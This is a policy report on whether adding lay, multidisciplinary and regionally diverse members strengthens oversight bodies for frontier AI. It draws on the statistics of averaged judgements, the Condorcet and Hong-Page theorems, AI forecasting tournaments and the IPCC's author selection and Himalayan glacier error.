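# Does Broad Lay and Multidisciplinary Membership Strengthen or Weaken Technical Oversight of AI?

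## What oversight bodies decide and who can sit on them

An AI oversight body is a group with a formal role in assessing AI systems it does not build, setting rules for them, or deciding what their makers may do with them. This report concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A body that oversees these companies needs technical skill, independence from the people it watches, and enough public acceptance for its decisions to hold. People disagree about who should sit on one. Some would appoint only specialists in machine learning and security. Others would add lawyers, doctors and scientists from more countries, or reserve places for people with no technical training. Who is right may depend on which part of the body's work they have in mind.

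The question became practical in the United States in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, which removed them from public access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national-security review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That month another developer, OpenAI, limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and in July it got permission for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement amounts to licensing. The sequence of events is on the public record, but the standard that officials applied is not. Officials finalised a framework for testing models in August, and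 the White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Three bills now before Congress would give the work a legal basis. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

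### Four tasks

"Oversight" covers at least four jobs. A body can assess evidence by testing a model and estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. It can decide how much risk is acceptable. It can write technical requirements, such as the tests a company must run or the way it must protect a trained model from theft. And it can decide whether a company may release a particular model at a given time.

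Older safety-critical industries keep the job of setting acceptable risk fairly distinct from the job of checking whether a product meets it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the sequence in international risk-management standards. An organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies and analyses the risks, compares the results with the criteria, and reduces any risks that exceed them before it releases the product. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than the companies it regulates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. An engineer can check a design against that limit without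 judging whether the limit is right.

A limit of this sort is a risk threshold, which is a level of estimated risk, fixed in advance, above which an action is not allowed. Fixing it in advance matters because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. But as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, companies then have an incentive to underestimate the risk instead.

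Frontier AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ability is easier to test than risk, but it is only a proxy for risk, and a company can name a test without setting a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer whose policy calls for measuring a model's accuracy on public biology benchmarks without specifying what level of accuracy would be worrying, so its staff could run every listed test and still not know when to stop a release.

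Legislation can blur the jobs too. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, a Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements, the developer would write its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and a licensed private verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions were good enough. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would therefore have to decide how much benefit justifies a chance of mass death, and an auditor's training does not equip anyone to decide that for other people.

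Separating these tasks also eases the usual dispute between experts and the public. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out both sides. It gives two arguments for expert leadership: scientific truth comes from testing rather than agreement, and public deliberation is slow while AI moves fast. The first is a good reason to let specialists assess evidence, but it has no bearing on how much risk people should have to accept. The second applies most strongly to individual cases and much less to thresholds, which a body can set before any case arrives. Ter-Minassian offers the COVID-19 lockdowns as an example of expertise rightly overriding public opinion. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but their expertise could not settle whether preventing them was worth closing schools.

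### One release decision, taken apart

An oversight body may have to decide whether a company can release a model that tests suggest might help someone make a biological weapon.

As a single yes-or-no question, this seems to belong to biologists and security experts. Much of it does. These parts have a correct answer, even where nobody yet knows it:

- Which steps of the work does the model help with: having the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it for use, or releasing it?
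- How much of that help could the same person already get from textbooks, search engines or other models?
- How many people want to make such a weapon, and what stops them at present?
- How easily can a user get round the model's safeguards?
- If an attack succeeded, how many people would it probably injure or kill?
- What good would the release do, in medical research for example, and how much of it would a delay or tighter safeguards cost?

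Other parts would stay open even if every factual answer were in hand:

- How much extra danger is worth accepting for those benefits, given that the people who gain and the people at risk may be different people?
- How much expense and delay may a regulator demand in return for a further cut in the risk?
- How cautious should the body be when the estimates are poor?
- How much weight should harm to future generations carry?

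Koessler and colleagues identify the first three of these as the trade-offs that anyone setting a threshold has to handle, and add that companies already settle them implicitly each time they release a model. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the thresholds, but would have thresholds inform decisions rather than dictate them while risk estimates remain so unreliable.

Some questions that look technical involve a choice about values. The most important is which baseline to use. Analysts often measure the extra risk that a model adds, compared with either a world without AI or a world in which competitors already sell something similar. Ziosi and colleagues warn that under the second baseline, total risk can rise gradually while each new model appears to add almost nothing. The time window is a similar choice. A body that counts only harm within a year of release leaves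 out any weapon that takes several years to develop. Specialists can describe the effects of these choices, but they have no special authority to make them.

No single speciality covers all the factual questions. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. Governments hold the intelligence on who might attempt an attack. A panel of only machine-learning researchers, however good, would have to guess the answers to half the questions.

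### Kinds of breadth

Calls for broader membership tend to treat different reasons for including people as if they were the same. Ziosi and colleagues cite a technical standard that lists the people whose interests the designers of a self-driving car should consider, including pedestrians, disability advocates, taxi unions, ridesharing companies, urban planners and safety inspectors. All of them have some claim to be heard, but for different reasons. Urban planners know things that the engineers do not, pedestrians may be hit by the car, and taxi unions have members to defend and paid staff to do it.

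Adding disciplines adds knowledge. A microbiologist and an intelligence analyst would both improve the answers to the factual questions above, but a committee drawn from ten university departments would still consist entirely of academics. Adding countries can bring in knowledge of local conditions and may give more governments a reason to accept the result. This has some force for frontier AI because companies sell it worldwide and the harm could occur anywhere. The two are often combined. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, selects its experts by both field and region.

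A *lay member* is someone who is not a specialist in the technical field that the body judges. A retired judge and a bus driver would both be lay members of a biosecurity panel, though they would contribute very different things. Some bodies, such as bioethics commissions and professional regulators, reserve seats for lay members. Citizens' assemblies instead choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the group resemble the population.

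*Affected groups*, such as patients or workers whose jobs are at stake, are narrower than the public. *Organised interests* are companies, unions and campaign groups, whose representatives answer to an employer or a membership. Technical standards bodies rely largely on these representatives to draft their rules. If an affected group has no organisation, an open invitation to participate will mostly bring in other people.

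*Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* (McKay, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of involving the public in research that trains AI on medical records: citizen forums, patient groups, and lay seats on the committees that control access to the data. Forums aim for "statistical" representation, meaning a cross-section of the population, while patient groups aim for "typical" representation, meaning people who share an experience such as surviving cancer. Patients can speak for a particular interest, and McKay and colleagues caution against treating their views as the public's. Several studies have also found that patient groups over-represent white, older, middle-class and well-educated people.

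No arrangement did well on everything. The forums were the most inclusive but had the least influence, because they meet for perhaps a week, write a report and disband, and no one is required to act on it. The access committees typically have only a couple of lay members, but those members share in the actual decision and learn from one case to the next. The committees also have reason to pick lay people who are comfortable with technical detail, so their lay members may already be partly specialists. These ratings come from published literature and the usual features of each arrangement, not from a trial, and exceptions surely exist. More representative arrangements seem to have less power, so a designer who asks simply for "public involvement" could get a representative body with little influence or a less representative one that shares in decisions.

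### Three outcomes and how to measure them

*Technical competence* is a body's ability to correctly answer the factual and engineering questions in its remit. In principle, it is the easiest of the three outcomes to measure. Researchers can ask members for probabilities and score them once the results are known, compare a body's findings with those of later investigations, or plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the body finds it. None of these methods works well for catastrophes, which are so rare that the event needed to test an estimate may never happen.

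*Capture* is the steering of a body away from its public purpose and towards the interests of those it oversees or those who appoint it. Resistance to capture is harder to observe because the people involved have little reason to publicise a failure. The available measures are indirect: who pays the members, where they work before and after serving, whose wording appears in the final rule, and whether the published findings match what the staff wrote.

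*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two unnamed former officials who said that CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, was asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The reported facts fit both views, and the centre had stopped publishing the research that might have shown which was right.

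*Perceived legitimacy* is how far people accept a body's right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. Researchers can measure it by studying people who dislike a decision, because approval from people who like the decision reveals little about it. A survey experiment can describe the same unwelcome decision to everyone, randomly vary the membership of the body that made it, and compare how many people accept it. Ter-Minassian cites work by Arras and Braun as experimental evidence that inclusive consultation can raise the legitimacy of regulation. Researchers can also check whether companies comply and whether the losers go to court. Neither measure shows that a body deserves its acceptance, since a captured committee with a good reputation would also score well.

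### Limits of the comparison

Hardly anyone has randomly assigned real decisions to whole oversight bodies that differ only in their membership. Researchers have run randomised experiments with small groups in laboratories and with descriptions of committees in surveys. Both help, but most knowledge of actual institutions comes from case studies, and institutions differ in many ways at once. For example, CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so comparing the two would reveal at least as much about the effects of funding as about the effects of membership.

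Few cases have a known right answer. If a government allows a release and no attack follows, the risk may have been low or everyone may have been lucky. If it blocks the release, nobody finds out what would have happened. The export controls of June 2026 lasted eighteen days, and later events are unlikely to show whether that was too long or too short.

The institutions with the longest records also work in fields that move more slowly than AI. France's citizens' convention on climate met for seven sessions over several months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to government approval for a broad launch in twelve days. Lessons from climate, medicine and engineering standards therefore apply more safely to setting thresholds, which a body can do on its own timetable, than to ruling on a model that is ready for release.

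## When an extra member makes a group's judgement more accurate

Some factual questions in a release decision have numerical answers, such as how many of a hundred novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help. The effect of another member on the accuracy of a panel's estimate depends on how large the new member's errors are and how closely they match the panel's existing errors. Someone who knows less than everyone else on the panel can therefore still improve the estimate if their errors are different enough.

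### Averaging estimates

Suppose the true number of novices is 20. One member guesses 10 and another guesses 26. Their average, 18, is closer to the truth than either guess, because one member erred low and the other high. An identity covers every case of this kind:

*group's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their estimates*

Here the members' squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. Each guess is 8 away from the group's average, so the variance is 64. Subtracting 64 from 68 leaves 4, the square of the group's error of 2.

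Variance is never negative, so the group's squared error cannot exceed the average of its members' squared errors, though it can easily exceed the best member's. Disagreement does not in itself make the group more accurate, because a wild guess raises the members' average squared error as well as the variance. If the second member had guessed 60, the variance would have risen from 64 to 625, but the group's average would have been 35 and its squared error 225.

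To use the identity you need the true answer, which a designer choosing members does not have. A designer can still reason about the errors that members are likely to make. Suppose each of n members makes errors that average zero over many questions and have variance s². Suppose also that the errors of any two members have correlation r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The error of the group's average then has variance

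*s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n*

Suppose ten experts have s² = 1 and r = 0.5, perhaps because they read the same papers and relied on the same tests. The formula gives a variance of 0.55. For n independent experts it would be 1/n, so these ten are only as accurate as about 1.8 independent ones. Adding five more like them would only reduce the variance to 0.53, and no number of them could bring it below 0.5.

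If five outsiders join the panel, their errors might each have a variance of 4 but be unrelated to the experts' errors and to each other's. The experts then contribute 10² × 0.55 = 55 to the variance of the summed errors, and the outsiders contribute 5 × 4 = 20. The variance of the panel's average error is therefore (55 + 20) / 15² = 0.33. Each outsider knows much less than the experts, but adding the five of them improves the panel far more than adding five more experts would. This result is sensitive to the assumptions, though.

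| Panel, all members weighted equally | Variance of the group's error |
|---|---|
| Ten experts | 0.55 |
| Ten experts and five more of the same kind | 0.53 |
| Ten experts and five independent outsiders, variance 4 | 0.33 |
| The same, but the outsiders' errors correlate with each other at 0.5 | 0.51 |
| The same, but the outsiders' errors also correlate with the experts' at 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Ten experts and five independent outsiders, variance 16 | 0.60 |

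If the outsiders' errors are independent, the break-even variance is 13.75, so outsiders can be very inaccurate without making the panel worse. Shared errors are a bigger danger than inaccuracy. If the five outsiders all got their ideas about AI from the same few news stories, most of the gain from adding them disappears. If the experts absorbed those stories too, adding the outsiders makes the panel considerably worse.

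Some of the harm comes from equal weighting. Even outsiders with a variance of 16 would reduce the group's error, to 0.47, if together they had about 15% of the weight instead of a third. In practice nobody knows the variances well enough to set weights precisely, and giving some members less weight may cause other problems.

The formula also leaves out bias, because it assumes that members' errors average zero, with some too high and others too low. If everyone on the panel underestimates the same thing, averaging their estimates preserves the underestimate, however many people take part.

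### Counting votes

Many bodies vote, and the standard result on the accuracy of majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same probability of being right, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty if that probability is above one half and falls towards zero if it is below.

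The theorem compares groups of equally competent voters, so it doesn't show that adding anyone who does better than chance will help. Newcomers may be less competent than the existing members. Five members who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 94.2% of the time. Adding four members who are each right 50% of the time lowers that figure to 86.9%. The newcomers' votes cancel out on average, but sometimes enough of them are wrong to overturn a correct majority among the original five. Each of the four would need to be right about 66% of the time for the panel to stay as accurate as before.

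Independence also matters when a group votes. If the five experts all rely on one test, they are right together or wrong together, and their majority is right only 80% of the time. Adding four members cannot change the result, however well informed they are, because the five experts always outvote them. A knowledgeable minority moves the answer when a body averages estimates, but may have no effect under majority rule. A body that wants to benefit from unusual knowledge on factual questions would therefore do better to collect estimates than to vote.

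### "Diversity trumps ability"

Averages and votes combine answers that people have already reached. In 2004 the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about groups whose members improve on each other's work, and they summed it up in the phrase "diversity trumps ability". It is probably the best-known mathematical argument for mixed groups. The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions and a pool of "problem solvers", each of which is a rule that takes a starting solution and returns another. With the corrections that critics have made, it assumes that:

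- all solvers rank the solutions in the same way, one solution is best, and no two are equally good;
- no solver ever makes a solution worse, and applying the same solver twice achieves no more than applying it once;
- every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point;
- for every solution except the best, some solver in the pool can improve on it;
- one solver has a higher average performance than any other;
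- members of a group take turns improving the current solution until nobody can improve it further;
- the pool contains unlimited copies of each solver.

The conclusion is that, with probability one, there are numbers N and a smaller N₁ such that a group of N₁ solvers drawn at random outperforms the N₁ best solvers from a separate random draw of N.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The best solver turns a into b and c into d, but cannot improve b. A second solver can only turn b into c, and a third can only turn a into b. Averaged over the four starting points, the best solver scores ¾ and the others 11/16 each. Starting from a, the best solver alone stops at b. If the second solver joins, it turns b into c, and the best solver then turns c into d.

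The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the theorem to defend democracy as a way of finding good answers. Landemore argues that nobody can predict which problems a society will face, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking it will need. Including everyone on equal terms secures the widest range of ways of thinking, which Landemore considers more important to a group's performance than individual competence. The argument supports replacing elected representatives with randomly selected citizens. Landemore adds that even if the argument doesn't describe real democracies, it can serve as a standard for judging them.

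Mathematicians have criticised both the theorem and this use of it. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem was false as published, because Hong and Page had omitted the condition that no two solutions are equally good. Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool working together always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails.

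The random draws make this hard to see, so Thompson replaces them with dice. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, which gives a group that always succeeds. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly pick the best solver more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one solver. By assumption, fifty copies can do no more than one, so the random group, which contains every solver, has outperformed what is in effect a single individual.

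Hong and Page illustrated their result with an employer choosing between the 20 applicants with the highest test scores and 20 picked at random from a thousand. Romaniega points out that the theorem does not make that comparison, because 20 real high scorers would differ from each other and could divide up the work. The theorem also implies that a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the best answer, which few real committees do. Romaniega then proves a rival theorem in which members can block each other's suggestions and a more able, less varied group beats a fully varied one with slightly less ability. Romaniega does not claim that this result has social significance either, but it shows how much the choice of assumptions affects which group does better.

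One of Romaniega's criticisms goes too far. The paper states that in the four-solution example, a group without the best solver cannot outperform that solver. But the second and third solvers together reach c when they start at a, b or c, and stay at d when they start there. Their average is 13/16, against ¾ for the best solver alone. Two weaker solvers with different strengths can therefore beat the strongest individual, though the example doesn't show whether they would beat a well-chosen team of strong solvers.

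Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, and most of the replies to Thompson have focused on it. Each solver was a list of three step lengths for searching 2,000 points with random values. Ten random solvers outperformed the ten best, and Thompson reproduced the result. But when Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity score, each did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which suggests that randomness rather than diversity explained the result. Romaniega lists Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019) among the replies. Singer defends diversity as the explanation and argues that much depends on how it is measured. The disputed measure is crude, since it gives the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) the maximum score for difference even though they contain the same three steps.

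An extra member helps a group if they can make progress where the others are stuck and the others recognise that progress. For example, a laboratory technician might know that a step the specialists on a biosecurity panel consider routine usually fails. This is a reason to look for people with knowledge the panel lacks, but it gives little support to choosing members at random. The reasoning also holds only where members agree on what counts as a better answer, so it doesn't apply when a panel is deciding how much risk is worth accepting.

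### Discussion and independence

In the earlier example, five independent outsiders cut the variance from 0.55 to 0.33. If they first listen to the experts and each move halfway towards the experts' average, the variance is 0.40. If they adopt the experts' view completely, it returns to 0.55, the same as without them. If all fifteen people follow one forceful expert, it rises to 1. The panel looks more united at each step, and readers of its report could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

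However, discussion lets members share what they know. If one of fifteen members knows that a company tested its model with a safeguard switched off, that member's estimate counts for only a fifteenth of the average, but telling the others can correct everyone's estimate.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to keep the benefits of discussion while reducing its drawbacks. Members first give their estimates and reasons privately. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, members revise their estimates in private, and after two or more rounds the facilitator combines the final answers, often by taking the median. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to rank. Only the first-round estimates are fully independent, because everyone then sees the same summary, so they are worth keeping. If the spread narrows and nobody has offered a new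 argument, members have probably conformed. On a mixed panel, lay members lose the most independence if they hear the specialists first.

Group members do not always conform, and on AI risk they have continued to disagree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that paired specialists with "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records of predicting events. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, yet neither materially changed the other's mind. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

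In a smaller study of 22 people by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, domain experts who were worried about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. A sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters put it at 0.12%. An average would hide this disagreement, which a regulator needs to know about. The participants worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. For a divided panel, that seems more useful than averaging its estimates.

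### Experts, generalists and the public on AI

The 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues describe gathered forecasts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The organisers also surveyed a sample of educated members of the public. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

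Across those questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the third percentile. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, so combining forecasts mattered far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the medians did not clearly beat it either.

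The results on the AI questions were different. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
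| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialist knowledge helped here, but the experts were also surprised. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which found a similar pattern between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and kept guessing too low, while machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, an open forecasting website, both forecast well, so a broad group can do well on technical questions too.

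Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks four kinds of expert (computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy experts), as well as superforecasters and the public, for regular forecasts. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of the four kinds of expert. Disagreement between individuals accounted for about half of the total variation in expert forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Choosing experts from several fields would therefore not have guaranteed a different average view of how fast AI would progress, though it might still have helped with questions on which experts in those fields know different things.

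The shared view was too cautious. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' paper gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several LEAP forecasts with what happened. Todd, who sits on the panel, had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists forecast. The score reached 94% by September. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. This is one panellist's tally of selected questions, so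 it carries less weight than the institute's own scoring, but it supports the same conclusion.

Forecasters do not always miss by this much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a separate survey was close to the result on four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tested cybersecurity skills. Some respondents had apparently not extended the existing trend on that test.

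The ranking of the groups is not fixed either. In April and May 2026 LEAP asked about a measure from the evaluator METR: the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The superforecasters, who are generalists, had become more bullish than the experts. They expected models to reach eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

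These errors are mostly in one direction, so averaging does not remove them. If the experts guess too low and the newcomers guess lower still, a wider panel does worse on that question. Lay members might do better after a briefing of the kind that citizens' assemblies provide, so the public's weak scores are not conclusive evidence against including them. But the scores make it hard to argue that adding unbriefed members of the public to a panel will improve its forecasts of AI capabilities.

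*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a cleaner test of group size by comparing teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. A score of zero means a tie. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question, which was statistically indistinguishable from a tie, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The other 264 bots added plenty of variety, but they were too inaccurate for the larger team to benefit from it.

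For the gravest risks, even a good forecasting record may be a poor guide to whom to appoint. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

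## Selecting experts by discipline and region: the IPCC

The performance of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is harder to score than that of a group of forecasters, but the panel has combined experts from many fields and countries since 1988 and was the model for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The IPCC does only one of the four oversight tasks, assessing evidence. It reviews published research for governments and does not decide how much warming is acceptable. It reserves no seats for lay members, so its record is evidence only about breadth among experts.

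The IPCC divides its work among three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts, and Working Group III ways of limiting it.

### How the IPCC chooses its authors

The IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure in an appendix to its governing principles. Scientists and officials draft an outline of the report, and governments approve it. Each government's "focal point", often an environment ministry or weather service, then nominates experts, as do approved observer organisations. The elected scientists who lead each working group, known as its bureau, choose from these nominees and can add people whose publications they know. They aim for author teams that reflect:

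- the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise;
- geographical balance, with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more;
- a mixture of people with and without experience of the IPCC;
- gender balance.

The rules do not rank these aims. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) reports one participant's description of a three-stage method. The selectors first voted for the best-qualified scientists. Staff then proposed names to improve regional balance and diversity. After these two stages, about 80% of the places were filled. The selectors looked for missing disciplines last, using the remaining fifth. Other working groups may do it differently.

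Each chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed country and one from a developing or transition economy. They manage a team of lead authors, who write the text and can ask contributing authors for material. Two to four review editors check that the team deals properly with comments from outside experts and governments, but the lead authors have the final say. The IPCC does not pay any of them for this work.

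Much of the selection happens before the bureau sees the nominations. The UN and the IPCC commissioned a review from the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies. That review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), records complaints from developing-country scientists that their focal points overlooked the best candidates or put politics first. *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a book chapter based largely on interviews with participants, cites a survey in which only half the focal points from developing and transition economies had nominated anyone for the fourth assessment, compared with over 90% of those from developed countries.

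Rich countries can disrupt nominations too. In February 2025 President Trump pulled the United States out of an IPCC planning meeting and ordered federal scientists to stop work on the assessment. The country still has 55 authors in the current cycle, some of whom may have been selected because observer organisations can nominate people.

### What the numbers measure

| Assessment | Nominees | Experts chosen | Share chosen |
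|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 3,598 | 831 | 23% |
| Sixth | 2,858 | 721 | 25% |
| Seventh | 3,771 | 664 | 18% |

The figures for the fifth and sixth assessments come from Standring's *Participant Diversity*, and those for the seventh from the IPCC (2025). The seventh assessment's 664 experts come from 111 countries, and 51% of them are from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44% in the sixth. In 1990, 35 authors from 12 countries compiled the first report on physical science, with one lead author each from Brazil, China and India.

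Women make up 46% of the new group, up from 33% in the sixth assessment according to the IPCC's 2025 announcement, or from 44% according to its *Progress Reports* (2026). An earlier IPCC count of 32% supports the lower figure.

Regional balance also depends on whether authors are counted by citizenship or by institution. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that half the authors are citizens of countries in the global south but only 42% work at institutions there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries. A Kenyan scientist in London may know things about Kenya that British colleagues do not, but reads the same journals and goes to the same seminars. Counting by institution instead raises Saudi Arabia's total, with thirteen authors at Saudi institutions, one of them at the oil company Saudi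 Aramco, and only five authors who are Saudi citizens.

Broad categories also obscure how few authors come from the poorest countries. According to Standring, countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14% of authors in the sixth assessment.

### Has breadth made the reports more accurate?

Sea level provides one of the few long-range tests of the IPCC's projections. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. The observed rise was about 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 cm combined. These errors partly cancelled, as opposite errors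 do when a panel averages its guesses.

Scientists at the time knew little about how warming oceans could destabilise Antarctic ice from below, so adding more authors who had read the same research would probably not have helped.

The projection is a good result for the IPCC, but it is not evidence that breadth helps, because a much narrower group produced it. *The Order of Scientific Assessment* describes how, in the first two assessments, scientific standing determined who led a chapter, and authors often brought in colleagues from their own institutions. The long-range projections of today's broader teams will take decades to test in the same way.

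Comparing author teams directly would be more informative. Standring documents who writes the reports but does not test whether more diverse teams write better ones. The IPCC publishes drafts, review comments, authors' replies and corrections, so a researcher could check whether chapters with broader teams contained fewer errors.

The comparison would need care, because subject matter affects both diversity and error rates. Working Group II has more authors from developing countries than Working Group I and relies on weaker literature. In the third assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of Working Group I's references but only 59% of Working Group II's. A raw comparison could therefore make diversity look harmful when the sources caused the errors.

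Some insiders doubt that accuracy is the main benefit of selecting experts by discipline and region. One told Standring and Lidskog that six well-chosen white European men could write a very good report, but that it would have "a fraction of the impact".

### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

The IPCC's best-known error appeared in Working Group II's 2007 chapter on Asia. The chapter described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, giving a decline in their area from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Their actual area is about 33,000 square kilometres.

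Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, traced the area figures to a 1996 paper by V. M. Kotlyakov, which projected that all glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink by that amount by 2350. A 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* gave the year as 2035 and applied the figures to the Himalayas. It also predicted that the glaciers would disappear by 2035, and attributed this prediction to a scientific study that did not contain it.

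The IPCC chapter cited a report by the campaign group WWF, but the chapter's wording closely matches the magazine's. Its table of glacier retreat also contains the same error as the magazine, which divided a retreat of 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121 and got 135 metres a year instead of 23. The WWF report has the correct rate.

Several reviewers came close to catching the error:

- David Saltz, from a desert research institute, pointed out that the two sentences contradicted each other. The authors replied that they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text alone.
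- Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University cited evidence that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers, though another section of their own chapter cited at least one of them.
- The Japanese government questioned how probable the melting was. The authors inserted the word "likely" in one sentence.
- The Indian government, commenting on the draft summary, called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should go. The authors removed the regional boxes from the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

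Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and lead author in Working Group I, says he also warned the IPCC in 2006. The IPCC (2010) admitted in January 2010, nearly three years after publication, that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied.

Weak cross-checking and, to a lesser extent, careless handling of sources seem to have caused the error, rather than breadth. The IPCC as a whole had the knowledge to prevent it, since Working Group I had glaciologists who had covered the subject correctly. The reviewers who objected included a non-specialist and two Asian governments, but the text was not corrected. Kaser said in MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) that a single Working Group I glaciologist would have caught the mistake by reading the other group's report carefully.

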